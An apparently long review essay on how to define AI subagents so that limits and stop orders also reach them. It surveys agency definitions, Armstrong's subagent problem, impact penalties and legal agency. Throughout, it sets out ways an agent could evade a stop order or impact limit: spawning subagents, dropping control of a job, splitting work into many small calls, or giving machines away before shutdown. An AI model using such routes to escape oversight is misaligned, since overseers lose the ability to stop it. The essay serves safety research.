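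The results mostly match intuition. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. But the results also depend on which goals the observer considers. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only if the observer allows for such switches. Otherwise, its agent score is 92.14 and the device description scores better. The wall-following triangle might also have scored better as an agent if the four goals had included patrolling the edge of the grid. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

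By this test, the renaming script is clearly a device. A single call to a translation model probably isn't, for the same reason as AlphaGo's network. The model contains billions of numbers, and "it wants to translate this page into English" is a far shorter description than listing them. The test therefore tends to classify large trained networks as agents whenever they are good at something, even if they can only return text.

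Another weakness is that the test uses only what a system actually did. Suppose a manufacturer had wired the robot in the corridor with just three rules: go on if the way east is clear, turn north at a wall, and go on if the way north is clear. It would have made the same ten moves and scored the same 99.4%. If somebody moved the charging point to the other end of the corridor, this robot would still walk east.

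### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on that kind of change. It counts a system as an agent when the system would adapt its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions affected the world differently. The paper makes a similar criticism of Orseau and colleagues, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe but would not grow if the pipe were wider. It adds that the earlier test gives little evidence about a system with few possible behaviours, since no goal can make the description of a single yes-or-no choice much shorter.

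The paper's example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, 30%. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will start going left. It will also switch if the cheese's probabilities stay the same but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

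The formal version separates events from the *mechanisms* behind them. The events include the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, makes sure the mouse can find out about the change, and checks whether its policy changes.

Two further experiments show what the mouse's goal is. In the first, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. In the second, the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, so it should stop adapting. This rules out systems that change for unrelated reasons, such as a program that runs differently whenever its server gets hot, because they will still change when their output has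 no effect.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies all the agents and their goals under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy available and that the experimenter can change any mechanism at will. Real created processes won't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but it is often easy to imagine the basic test, which is to change the effects of the process's actions, make sure the process can find out, and see whether it acts differently.

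### Thermostats and their designers

If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. By this definition, the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

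Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, in the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Once the developers freeze the policy after training, it can no longer adapt to such changes, so it generally isn't an agent by itself. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that people looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include that process.

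The same reasoning applies to the directory agent and its script. If the publisher had wanted the photographs sorted by street instead of by shop, the agent would have written a different script. The script doesn't adapt without the agent, which is a good reason to call it a tool.

It works less well for the nightly job. On Monday, the agent can rewrite the job if a website changes its layout, so the two together adapt. On Wednesday, after the editor has stopped the agent, nothing adapts the job any more, but it still visits 400 websites a night. A stop order that covers only processes that are agents by themselves leaves the job running. Calling the job a tool gives the right result only if stopping an agent also means stopping its tools.

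A constrained agent could also exploit the distinction by adapting in advance. If a rule forbids it to leave other agents running, it can predict the likely events of the next month and write a long script with a fixed response to each. As long as the month goes roughly as expected, the script will serve the goal about as well as an agent would. This is Armstrong's worry about subagents built to pass the test. Counting the script as part of its creator deals with this worry, but it also makes every script an agent writes count as part of an agent.

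The definition also needs some care with language models, because what a model does depends on the text in its context window, even though its weights normally stay fixed while it works. If someone tells a second model instance that the delete command now only archives files, it will look for another way to delete them. If nobody tells it, it may work this out from what the command returns. Kenton and colleagues say people clearly count as agents partly because it is easy to tell them, in words, that the consequences of their actions have changed, and this is now true of language models too. A second instance with tools and an hour to work therefore probably passes the test, although its fixed weights make it look like a frozen policy.

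A small model that sorts photographs reads no messages and gets no feedback on its results, so it fails the test for goal-directed behaviour. A single translation call is harder to classify. The model would write differently if the prompt said the readers were children, but it gets no feedback on the translation's effect.

### Where does the policy end?

One could object that the second model instance follows one fixed policy rather than adapting it. That policy takes everything in the context window as input, including the news about the delete command. The long script raises the same question. If it includes a line for switching to a backup website when the main one is down, the script changes what it does but not its rule.

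Ryan Carey, who later wrote *Human Control* with Tom Everitt, made a general version of this objection in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper. Carey agreed that the definition works well once somebody has sorted a system's variables into events and mechanisms, but he objected that physical systems don't come sorted. An observer has to decide what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of its effects. For example, an observer would have to decide whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. Carey suspected that such questions have no right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

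Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, replied that the sorting comes naturally if a situation repeats. Whatever varies within a round is an event, and whatever can change only between rounds is a mechanism. Humans would have a different reflex if they had evolved in a different world, so the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat does from its designers. Everitt was more interested in what he called "proper agents", which adapt by themselves. Humans qualify because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably don't.

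The definition of a proper agent fits subagents better than the general definition of an agent, because a rule about subagents is mainly about what a process can do once its creator is no longer involved. But Everitt called his thoughts on proper agents half-developed, and repetition doesn't settle whether a language model is one, because the answer depends on what counts as a round. The model follows one policy throughout if each round is a whole task, but revises its policy every time it reads an error message if each round is a single command.

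Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. Jonathan Richens is an author of both this paper and *Discovering Agents*. According to Abel and colleagues, anyone who judges whether a system is an agent must first decide:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which variables to use when asking whether it causes its own actions
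- what makes a goal meaningful, since even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

They call these choices a reference frame. The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary with a person and a stick, which an observer can treat as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. They note that an observer judging whether a system adapts can count every change in its output as adaptation, or can treat the system as one fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their results depend on which variables the observer includes.

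The boundary matters especially when an agent creates another with the same goal, which is the case that worried Armstrong. Kenton and colleagues' procedure uses goals to distinguish agents, so if a robot assists a person and shares the person's goal, the procedure merges them into one agent. They regard this as a mistake to fix in later work. Until somebody fixes it, the procedure might fail to identify a new agent when the directory agent starts a second instance to pursue the same task.

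Merging isn't always a mistake, however. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of a critic, which learns to predict rewards, and an actor, which does whatever the critic rates highest. Only the two together aim at the reward itself. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a formal account of when observers can treat such a group as a single agent, roughly when a simpler model with one agent faithfully captures the group's behaviour. So the directory agent and its second instance may well be both two agents and one. If the publisher's rule is "no new agents", whether the second instance breaks it depends on which description the publisher uses. If the rule is "this agent must stop", the publisher can avoid the problem by stating that both have to stop.

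### Can a goal be found for anything?

A more radical doubt is whether agents and non-agents behave differently at all. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) develops an "as-if" view of agency, which concerns when a system behaves as if it had beliefs and goals and leaves open whether it really has them. McGregor had earlier helped devise the agents-and-devices test.

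The companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that for any deterministic process, meaning one that always responds to the same history in the same way, there is a goal and an imagined environment for which no other behaviour is as good. In the proof, the goal is to succeed at least once, and the environment gives a 75% chance of success at every step until the process departs from its actual behaviour. A single departure ends all further chance of success. The actual process is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other might fail. For example, a process that departed at its third step would fail if it had missed all three chances, which has a probability of 1 in 64.

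The renaming script therefore behaves exactly like a perfectly rational agent that believes all will be lost if it gives any file a different name. McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as in a sense a no-go result for recognising agents by their behaviour. It holds even for an observer who knows how the process would respond to every possible input sequence. They say their work calls into question whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can distinguish agents from devices, even in principle.

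The theorem shows that some goal always fits, but not that a simple one does. The goal in the proof has to spell out everything the process does, so for the renaming script it amounts to a copy of the script plus a belief about doom. Orseau and colleagues consider, as one option, halving a description's weight for every extra bit of length, which would leave a goal like this with almost no weight. Dennett dismissed the lectern's desire to stay put for much the same reason. McGregor and colleagues largely concede this. They say that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better or more natural, and that a belief like the one in the proof will rarely if ever be useful for explaining a real agent's behaviour.

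An even simpler way to attribute a goal to anything is to say that it values all outcomes equally, since every possible behaviour is then ideal. To deal with this, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it.

The as-if view is therefore right that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a process is goal-directed, and that an observer has to add a standard, such as simplicity or sensitivity to change. That is awkward for a science of agency but less so for a safety rule, because whoever publishes the rule can include the standard in it. The greater difficulty is that a capable agent may then look for processes that fall just outside the standard.

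### The eight test cases

None of these researchers discussed the eight test cases, so the table applies their reasoning to those cases. It leaves out the as-if view, under which a goal can be found for each of the eight. The last column covers each process apart from its creator.

| Test case | Dennett: does a goal help to predict it? | Armstrong: does it react and plan? | Orseau and colleagues: is a goal the better description? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had other effects? |
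|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One-off renaming script | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Nightly job | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Program that adjusts itself by feedback | Borderline | No, it only reacts | Borderline | Only if it learns what its actions do |
| 4. One translation call | Borderline | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| 5. Second model instance with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 6. Newly trained photo sorter | Borderline | No | Probably | No |
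| 7. Person paid for a photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Person hired to run a project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions differ on the feedback program and the two trained networks that do one narrow job. Orseau and colleagues compare the length of a system's goal with the length of its rule, so any skilled network looks like an agent. Kenton and colleagues look at how the system responds to change. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's frozen network would keep playing for more territory, so it is an agent by Orseau and colleagues' definition but not by Kenton and colleagues'. Their answer seems more useful for the photo sorter, which can't get around a limit that its creator didn't foresee. A newly trained model that could run the whole directory would be more like the second instance, and most of the definitions would count it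 as an agent.

Failing the test does not show that the feedback program is safe, though. Suppose its rule is to raise the advertising bid whenever the directory has fewer than a thousand visitors a day, and a change at the advertising site means that higher bids now bring fewer visitors. A program that learns how its bids affect traffic will lower them. One with a fixed rule will raise the bid, lose visitors and raise it again until the money runs out. Kenton and colleagues' definition counts only the program that learns as an agent, but the fixed-rule program most needs a budget and a stop button.

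All the definitions count the photographer as an agent but not the nightly job, which is unhelpful to the publisher here. The job kept running after the editor pressed the button, while the photographer's errand costs $15 and is over in an afternoon. Knowing whether a process pursues a goal gives some indication of how likely it is to find a way around a limit, which matters when deciding whether it needs its own impact penalty. But it gives very little indication of whether the process will still be running when somebody wants it to stop.

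## Degree of influence instead of a yes-or-no test

A test for goal-directedness classes the photographer and the project manager together, although one does a $15 errand and the other runs the directory. A rule could instead treat subagency as a matter of degree, so that the more a created process decides or changes, the more of its creator's constraints it inherits. Stuart Armstrong tried measuring this in two ways, by how much a process works out for itself and by how much difference it makes to the future.

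### A robot and a hundred doors

In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) imagines an AI called Clippy that wants a paperclip. The paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Somebody is about to put Clippy to sleep, but Clippy can first program a simple robot to open a door and fetch the paperclip. The robot has a sound recorder, and a few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, an announcement will reveal the right door.

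The robot gets the paperclip 1% of the time if it goes to a random door, but always gets it if it processes the announcement. An observer who sees only the results of many runs can therefore tell how much the robot worked out after its creator went to sleep.

Armstrong doesn't put a number on the difference, but *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a way to do it. The observer works out the probability of doing at least as well by chance, divides 1 by it and takes the logarithm to base 2. For the robot that listens, the probability is 0.01, which gives log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits of selection. Each bit halves the number of doors the robot might open.

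The gain equals the information in the announcement, since picking out one door in a hundred takes 6.6 bits. Touchette and Lloyd proved a general limit of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. For each bit a controller observes about a system, it can reduce the system's uncertainty by at most one bit more than the best controller that observes nothing. If the robot heard only which half of the corridor the paperclip was in, it would gain one bit, and its chance of success would double to 2%.

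Armstrong then adds a guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while one with a cannon has to locate the guard first. A robot with neither has to bargain with, seduce or trick the guard in conversation, which takes far more information processing. Armstrong suggests grading robots by adding more guards, other agents and other routes to the paperclip. The scale would run from a robot that carries out a fixed action prepared in advance, such as going to a random door, to one that Clippy has moved into and fully controls.

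Armstrong thought this would probably fail without something more, but didn't say exactly why. Both ends of the scale look doubtful. The robot with the bomb processes the least information of the three, yet people would most want to stop it. At the other end, a created process can do more than its creator could by taking it over, as an unrestricted superintelligence built by a restricted AI would.

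### What a score in bits leaves out

The same calculation gives strange results for the directory. Suppose the renaming script reads the location stored in each of the 3,000 photographs and picks the right shop out of 400 for each. The chance of getting them all right at random is 1 in 400³⁰⁰⁰, so the script scores 3,000 × log₂(400), or about 26,000 bits, while a project manager who finds the best of a thousand possible plans scores about 10. Yudkowsky noticed a related problem, that a program's raw score grows with every problem it solves, though people tend to credit it with no more than the effort of writing it.

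The score also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, assumes default probabilities for what happens if the agent doesn't act. In the corridor, the natural default is a robot that opens a random door. If the default is instead that no robot goes anywhere, the chance of getting the paperclip is zero and the score is infinite. One reader of the review argued that choosing the default is practically the whole problem. The reader also gave an example in which two buttons get enormously different scores, though they are equally easy to press, because one brings about the best possible world and the other delivers a taco.

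There may be no better formula. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) lists six reasonable requirements for a measure; for example, the score should rise whenever the expected result improves. The paper proves that any measure meeting all six is a rescaled version of expected utility, the measure it was supposed to improve on.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured *empowerment*, which is closer to influence. An agent's empowerment is how much an observer can learn about what happens later from the agent's choice of action. If an agent chooses equally often among four actions and each reliably leads to a different result, its empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same result, its empowerment is zero.

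Song and colleagues trained a program to estimate empowerment from records of what language-model agents saw and did. In one test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could administer an online shop, and it logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The program's estimates averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. The negative value is an estimation error, since true empowerment can't be below zero. Nobody had told the program that logging in was important, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect jumps in an agent's influence without listing every way they could happen.

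But Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. This is a serious gap for a rule about subagents, because the directory agent has this kind of influence when it instructs a second model instance or a photographer. Empowerment also ignores whether the agent achieves anything. If we record only which of the hundred doors ends up open, each of Clippy's robots has about 6.6 bits of empowerment, because its choice determines which door that is.

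Because the score doesn't measure success, it can be high even when an agent performs badly. In a simulated retail help desk, small models scored higher than a larger one because they invented invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. On a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model failed most of its tasks but scored quite high because it left for outside websites in 40% of its runs. This is a flaw if the score is supposed to measure ability, but a high score for leaving the test site is a useful warning for someone enforcing a limit on the agent.

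### Finding agents by their importance

Armstrong's other version, in *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), works backwards from the future. Armstrong considers a slice of the world around the moment when somebody switches on a superintelligent AI. Knowing about the AI would help most in predicting the future from that slice. Armstrong therefore defines an agent as the part of the slice that it would be most valuable to know about or to change.

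To make this more exact, Armstrong imagines a second AI that wants only to gather resources. It reads every detail of the slice but can pass only a little of what it learns to an active copy of itself. It would almost certainly report any rival agents, since they would use up resources it wants. An experimenter could instead let it change a few details of the slice and see which ones it chose.

A subagent could show up as a sudden shift of importance from one place to another. An AI could try to hide this shift by creating many independent subagents, none of them very important, so Armstrong suggests looking for importance that starts in one place and then disperses. An AI could also make every atom in the solar system important by basing its behaviour on a scrambled code computed from all their positions. Armstrong responds by imagining the same slice without the AI. The atoms' positions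 would no longer matter, so their importance must have come from the AI.

One reader commented that this is "really a definition of powerful things". Armstrong had already conceded that it doesn't exactly identify agents, but pointed out that anything it picks out by mistake must also be very important. That defence works well for deciding what to watch, but less well for deciding what should inherit a constraint. At the publisher's office, for example, the thing most worth knowing might be the password to the directory's database, which can't be given a duty to stop.

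A process can also seem unimportant when another process does the same work. If the directory agent sets up two identical nightly jobs, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still updates the opening hours. An observer who tested the jobs by removing one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

### Four targets for a rule

Armstrong sorts the ways of controlling subagents by what they rule out:

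1. **Existence.** The AI may intervene only in ways that are undetectable or don't disrupt anything, which should leave no room for a subagent.
2. **Creation.** The AI can choose only from a fixed set of outputs, none of which can build a subagent. The publisher could do this by giving the agent nothing but a form for entering opening hours, but it would then lose its scripts, translations and photographers.
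3. **Influence.** Subagents may exist, but the designers use a measure of importance to keep them from mattering much.
4. **Independence.** Subagents keep the same values as their creator. If the creator has a well-defined goal of dying, they should then die with it.

Armstrong considered the last two especially tricky. A formal measure of importance has to match what people mean by the word, and nobody had defined the goal of dying well enough to give it to an AI.

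A limit on influence can also fail because of how it is worded. A designer might require that an AI have little influence on the world if it stopped running, so that nothing could carry on its work. Armstrong points out that this gives the AI a reason to create powerful subagents that would carefully undo their work if anyone destroyed the AI. The AI would then meet the requirement while its subagents acted freely for as long as it kept running.

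### Can a limit on influence avoid the definition?

*The subagent problem is really hard* argues that designers who can't define subagents can't restrict them directly, but may be able to restrict what they do. A limit on an AI's total influence restricts its effects on the world, whether the AI causes them itself or through something it has made. It doesn't forbid subagents or require their destruction. In a comment on the 2016 post, Alex Mennen suspected that stopping a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than giving it no incentive to use them to get around its limits, and Armstrong agreed.

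The publisher could do something like this today, for example by limiting the directory's database to 50 changes a day. Nobody would have to decide whether a change came from the agent, a script or a person, because every change goes through the same database. The publisher would need separate limits for advertising, hiring and email, and the agent could still have effects that nobody had thought to measure.

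Armstrong raised the same concern about limits on influence in general. Any subagents still around can exploit any holes in the definition of "not having much influence". In 2015 Armstrong thought the most promising approach was to make an AI want to be undetectable in the future, because it would then erase all traces of itself, including its subagents. That might suit an AI that answers one question and disappears, but not the directory agent, whose purpose is to make a lasting change.

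Penalties tied to an agent's own power can miss the power that a helper gains. In the comments on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong and Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether designers can fix this without defining a subagent. Krakovna suggested a penalty that any helper would trigger, such as one on any departure from the state of the world just before the helper existed. Armstrong objected that this required identifying what a subagent is in general, a problem Armstrong felt was unsolvable. Krakovna replied that the designer only needs to distinguish the state before the helper's creation, in this case the starting state, from all other states.

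Krakovna seems right about that case. The directory agent is a harder case because it starts new processes all week. To measure from just before each helper's creation, the publisher has to know which of those processes are helpers. Measuring everything from the start of the week removes that requirement, but then every routine correction to the directory also counts.

Armstrong also had an objection that doesn't depend on definitions. Creating a helper may trigger the penalty and still be the least penalized way to get anything done. If the penalty is 0 for doing nothing, 20 for editing the directory one step at a time and 5 for creating a helper, a publisher who wants any work done has to allow a penalty of at least 5, and the agent will create the helper. Krakovna agreed that designers have to make this comparison, and had wanted only to show that creating a helper doesn't avoid the penalty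 entirely.

### Trying a threshold on the eight cases

A process either inherits a constraint such as a duty to stop or doesn't, so such constraints still need a cutoff on the scale. Suppose the publisher treats a created process as a subagent if it can spend more than $50 or change more than 100 listings in a day with the money and access the agent has given it. The table uses invented but plausible figures for the directory, which has 400 listings and a budget of $200.

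| Test case | On a normal day | At worst in one day | Over the threshold at worst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One-off renaming script | Renames 3,000 photographs, changes no listings | Gives them all the wrong names, changes no listings | No |
| 2. Nightly job | Changes 5 listings | Changes all 400 | Yes |
| 3. Program that adjusts itself by feedback | Spends $20 on advertising | Spends the whole budget | Yes |
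| 4. One translation call | Changes 1 listing | Changes 1 listing | No |
| 5. Second model instance with tools | Changes 60 listings | Changes all 400 and spends the whole budget | Yes |
| 6. Newly trained photo sorter | Picks photographs for 10 listings | Picks the wrong ones for all 400 | Yes |
| 7. Person paid for a photograph | Costs $15, affects 1 listing | Costs $15, affects 1 listing | No |
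| 8. Person hired to run a project | Changes 20 listings | Changes all 400 and spends the whole budget | Yes |

If the publisher judges the eight by a normal day, none is a subagent. Judging them by the worst day gives much better answers. It separates the photographer from the project manager, and the translation call from the second instance. It also covers the nightly job and the program that keeps raising its advertising bid, which most tests of goal-directedness miss.

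The answers depend heavily on what the publisher counts. The renaming script is under the threshold only because photograph names aren't listings. Changing one listing to replace a pharmacy's phone number with a fraudster's can do more damage than changing a hundred others. The publisher also has to estimate the worst day in advance, which is easy for a script and very hard for a person or a capable model.

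### Many small processes

An agent can avoid the threshold by splitting up the work. Instead of starting a second instance that could rewrite the whole directory, it can make 400 separate model calls that each rewrite one listing. Each call is far below the threshold, but together they change the directory just as much. Similarly, the agent could spend $195 of its budget sending 13 people on $15 errands without hiring anyone who counts as a subagent.

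One remedy is to add up everything the agent starts. The total is easy to calculate for dollars and listings, but it doesn't identify which process is the subagent, because the 400 calls exceed the threshold only when combined. The publisher could treat the whole group as one subagent, or it could stop classifying the calls and limit the agent's total influence, as Armstrong favoured.

Abilities are harder to add up than dollars. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that no single agent can produce. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator writes up the results. If each agent is tested separately on whether it can produce the report, each scores zero, so their scores add up to zero even though the group can produce it. *Optimisation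 Measures* doesn't solve this problem because it leaves open how to score a series of steps.

Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents, and that there might be no clear moment when it arrived. They therefore recommend testing what groups of agents can do together, watching for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, and tracking how fast the groups' abilities grow as well as whether they have passed a threshold. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adds that every agent in such a network could pass its own safety audit while the network had abilities that none of the audits covered.

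They count people as possible members of these groups. If the agents set the objectives and give people only narrow or physical tasks, the group can still qualify as general AI in a weaker sense. The photographer's role could be far too minor to make them a subagent and still supply an ability that the rest of the group lacks.

Testing a group of processes or adding up its effects requires knowing which processes belong to it. The publisher would therefore need a record of every process the agent starts, including the translation calls and the $15 errands, even if a threshold exempts small processes from inheriting constraints.

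It is also a poor guide to which processes should obey a stop order. Suppose the publisher limits the nightly job to changing five listings a night. Even in the worst case, the job is then far below the threshold, so it doesn't inherit the duty to stop. It can go on changing five listings a night for years after the editor presses the button.

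## Control and responsibility as the dividing line

A nightly job that may change only five listings has very little influence, but once the editor has pressed the button, nobody is left to direct it. That suggests drawing the line by control rather than influence. A process would be a tool as long as its creator decides what it does, and a subagent once it decides for itself. Lawyers treat delegation similarly, but they also ask who is responsible for any damage, and that may not be whoever controls the process. By Wednesday the agent no longer controls the job, but if the job fills the directory with wrong opening hours, the shopkeepers will still complain to the publisher.

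### A helper that might as well be a boulder

Armstrong argues for the control criterion in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In the paper's example, one robot builds another, which obeys whenever the first shouts "go south". The first robot can then bring about anything the second can do. Armstrong argues that if the first robot's control is total, the second robot's actions are really the first's own, and a limit on the first robot's power already covers them. An agent can therefore escape such a limit by building a helper only if it gives up some control over the helper.

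If a publisher words a rule to cover only what an agent controls, the agent can escape the rule by giving up control. It could start the nightly job, delete its own permission to edit the schedule, and truthfully report that it no longer controls the job. Classing every process as either a tool or a subagent prevents this, because a process that leaves the agent's control becomes a subagent and has to inherit the agent's constraints.

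Some processes can't inherit anything, though. Armstrong's helper only has to travel straight down a corridor, so it could be brainless, or even a boulder that the first robot sets rolling. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, but a program with a fixed course can't turn south either. Armstrong sees no clear difference between being kept on a path by momentum and being kept on it by code.

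In both cases the creator chose the whole path in advance and then lost the power to change it. For the renaming script, this hardly matters. People would treat the launch as the agent's act and the renamed files as its result, just as they would blame somebody who pushed a boulder downhill for whatever it hit. By the same reasoning, the publisher knows whom to blame for the nightly job, but the editor still can't stop it. Unlike somebody pushing a boulder, the agent can fix this before starting the job by adding a line that checks whether anyone has pressed the stop button.

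### Machines and subagents in a car factory

Mathematical models of agents sometimes leave out the distinction between tools and subagents. In one such model, an AI runs a factory that makes petrol cars, and people can press a button to make it switch to electric ones. The AI's possible actions include every command it could send to any machine or subagent that might exist. Commands to things it hasn't built yet have no effect. Building a machine is therefore mathematically the same as building a subagent, since each adds a physical process that may respond to the AI's commands. The model also doesn't distinguish a robot arm from a person whom the AI directs by sending messages.

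If the AI upgrades its own assembly line, it has built an *actuator*, a device through which it acts on the world. The upgraded line makes petrol cars only when the AI tells it to, so if somebody presses the button that changes the AI's goal, production changes too. The AI can also build a second line with its own controller, which makes ten petrol cars per time step without further orders. The AI has to send a signal to stop this line, and the signal arrives one step late, so the line makes ten more unwanted cars. If the controller can't process signals, the line never stops.

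If both kinds of controller cost the same, the basic corrigible version of the AI is indifferent between them. An extra penalty makes it choose the controller that can stop, but only because finished petrol cars count against the AI after the button press. A subagent that makes only petrol engines escapes the penalty, since the goal doesn't count engines.

The distinction is even harder to draw when people are involved. Suppose the AI founds and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for its cars. When somebody presses the button, the AI will probably stop paying the subsidy. It is much less clear that it has the right to disband the club, or a duty to stop the members from continuing with their own money. Property rights could set the boundary, so that a stop order covers only what the AI owns. In the directory example, the order would cover the nightly job but not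 the photographer. However, an agent could get around this limit by giving its machines away before anyone presses the button.

### Did the agent mean it to happen?

An agent can also get what it wants through others without commanding them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that can cover such cases. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to burn regardless.

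Suppose a photograph of the shopfront is worth 40 to the directory agent and the photographer charges 15, so hiring is worth 25 and not hiring is worth 0. The photographer climbs a fence to get a clear view. The agent intended to get the photograph, because if the photograph were going to arrive anyway, not hiring would be worth 40, which is more than hiring. It didn't intend the climb, because not hiring would still be worth 0 even if somebody were going to climb the fence anyway. But if the agent had passed over a cheaper photographer because only this one was willing to climb fences, the climb would be a means to the photograph, and the agent would have intended it too.

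The photographer's free choice makes no difference to whether the directory agent intended the result. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who signals to submarines to lure them into minefields. If the mines are in the east and the submarines go east because of the signal, the spy intentionally caused this, but not if the signal never arrives and a submarine happens to go east anyway. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects something it values. That effect can pass through another person's choice. Their formal model contains only one decision-maker, so it represents everyone else's behaviour in the same way as the weather. It can show what the directory agent meant to achieve through the photographer, but not whether the photographer is an agent.

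Intention is also too narrow for a safety rule. The directory agent set up the nightly job to keep the opening hours current. If it places no value on updates after its own shutdown, the later runs are an unintended side effect. The same goes for the diggers that Soares and colleagues imagined, which ignore the stop button. The agent left the stop function out of their software to save a little time, and didn't care whether they kept running. Ward and colleagues deliberately define what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent would cover the diggers, because it also includes the almost certain side effects of what somebody set out to do. Even indirect intent wouldn't cover an agent that forgot about its schedule, so a rule has to cover carelessness as well.

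Observers can test for intention by changing the situation and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple". But the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how, but it probably refused because the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious.

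### Agents and instruments in American law

American law treats software as a tool of the person using it. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the official commentary on the Restatement, which classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares such a program to a typewriter or a fax machine in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. According to DeMott, a program remains an instrumentality even if it malfunctions in ways its designer never anticipated. An employer may escape liability when an employee causes harm on a "frolic" of their own, but this exception doesn't apply to programs.

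In law, a subagent has to be a person. According to the American Law Institute, the agent who appoints the subagent must have authority to do so and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The directory agent can't appoint a legal subagent, because it isn't a legal agent itself. If the project manager is anybody's agent, the manager is the publisher's agent, and the software is merely what the publisher used to do the hiring. Alignment theorists see a chain from the publisher to the AI to the manager, but the law doesn't count the AI as a link in it.

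When everyone in the chain is human, who is responsible for a subagent's actions also depends on who is complaining. Under the Restatement, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal. But under California Civil Code § 2351, an agent who lawfully appoints a subagent is not responsible to third persons for what the subagent does. An estate agent could therefore be responsible to the seller for an assistant's mistake, but not to the buyer.

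Courts also have to decide how much control over a worker makes an employer liable for the worker's wrongs. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an agent is an employee if the principal directs, or may direct, "the manner and means" of the work, meaning how the agent does it as well as the result. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An independent contractor agrees to deliver a result and decides how to do it, and customers generally aren't liable for a contractor's wrongs. The Restatement's general definition of "agent" requires only that the agent act subject to the principal's control, but the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Agent and Principal* requires control of the manner and means for any agent.

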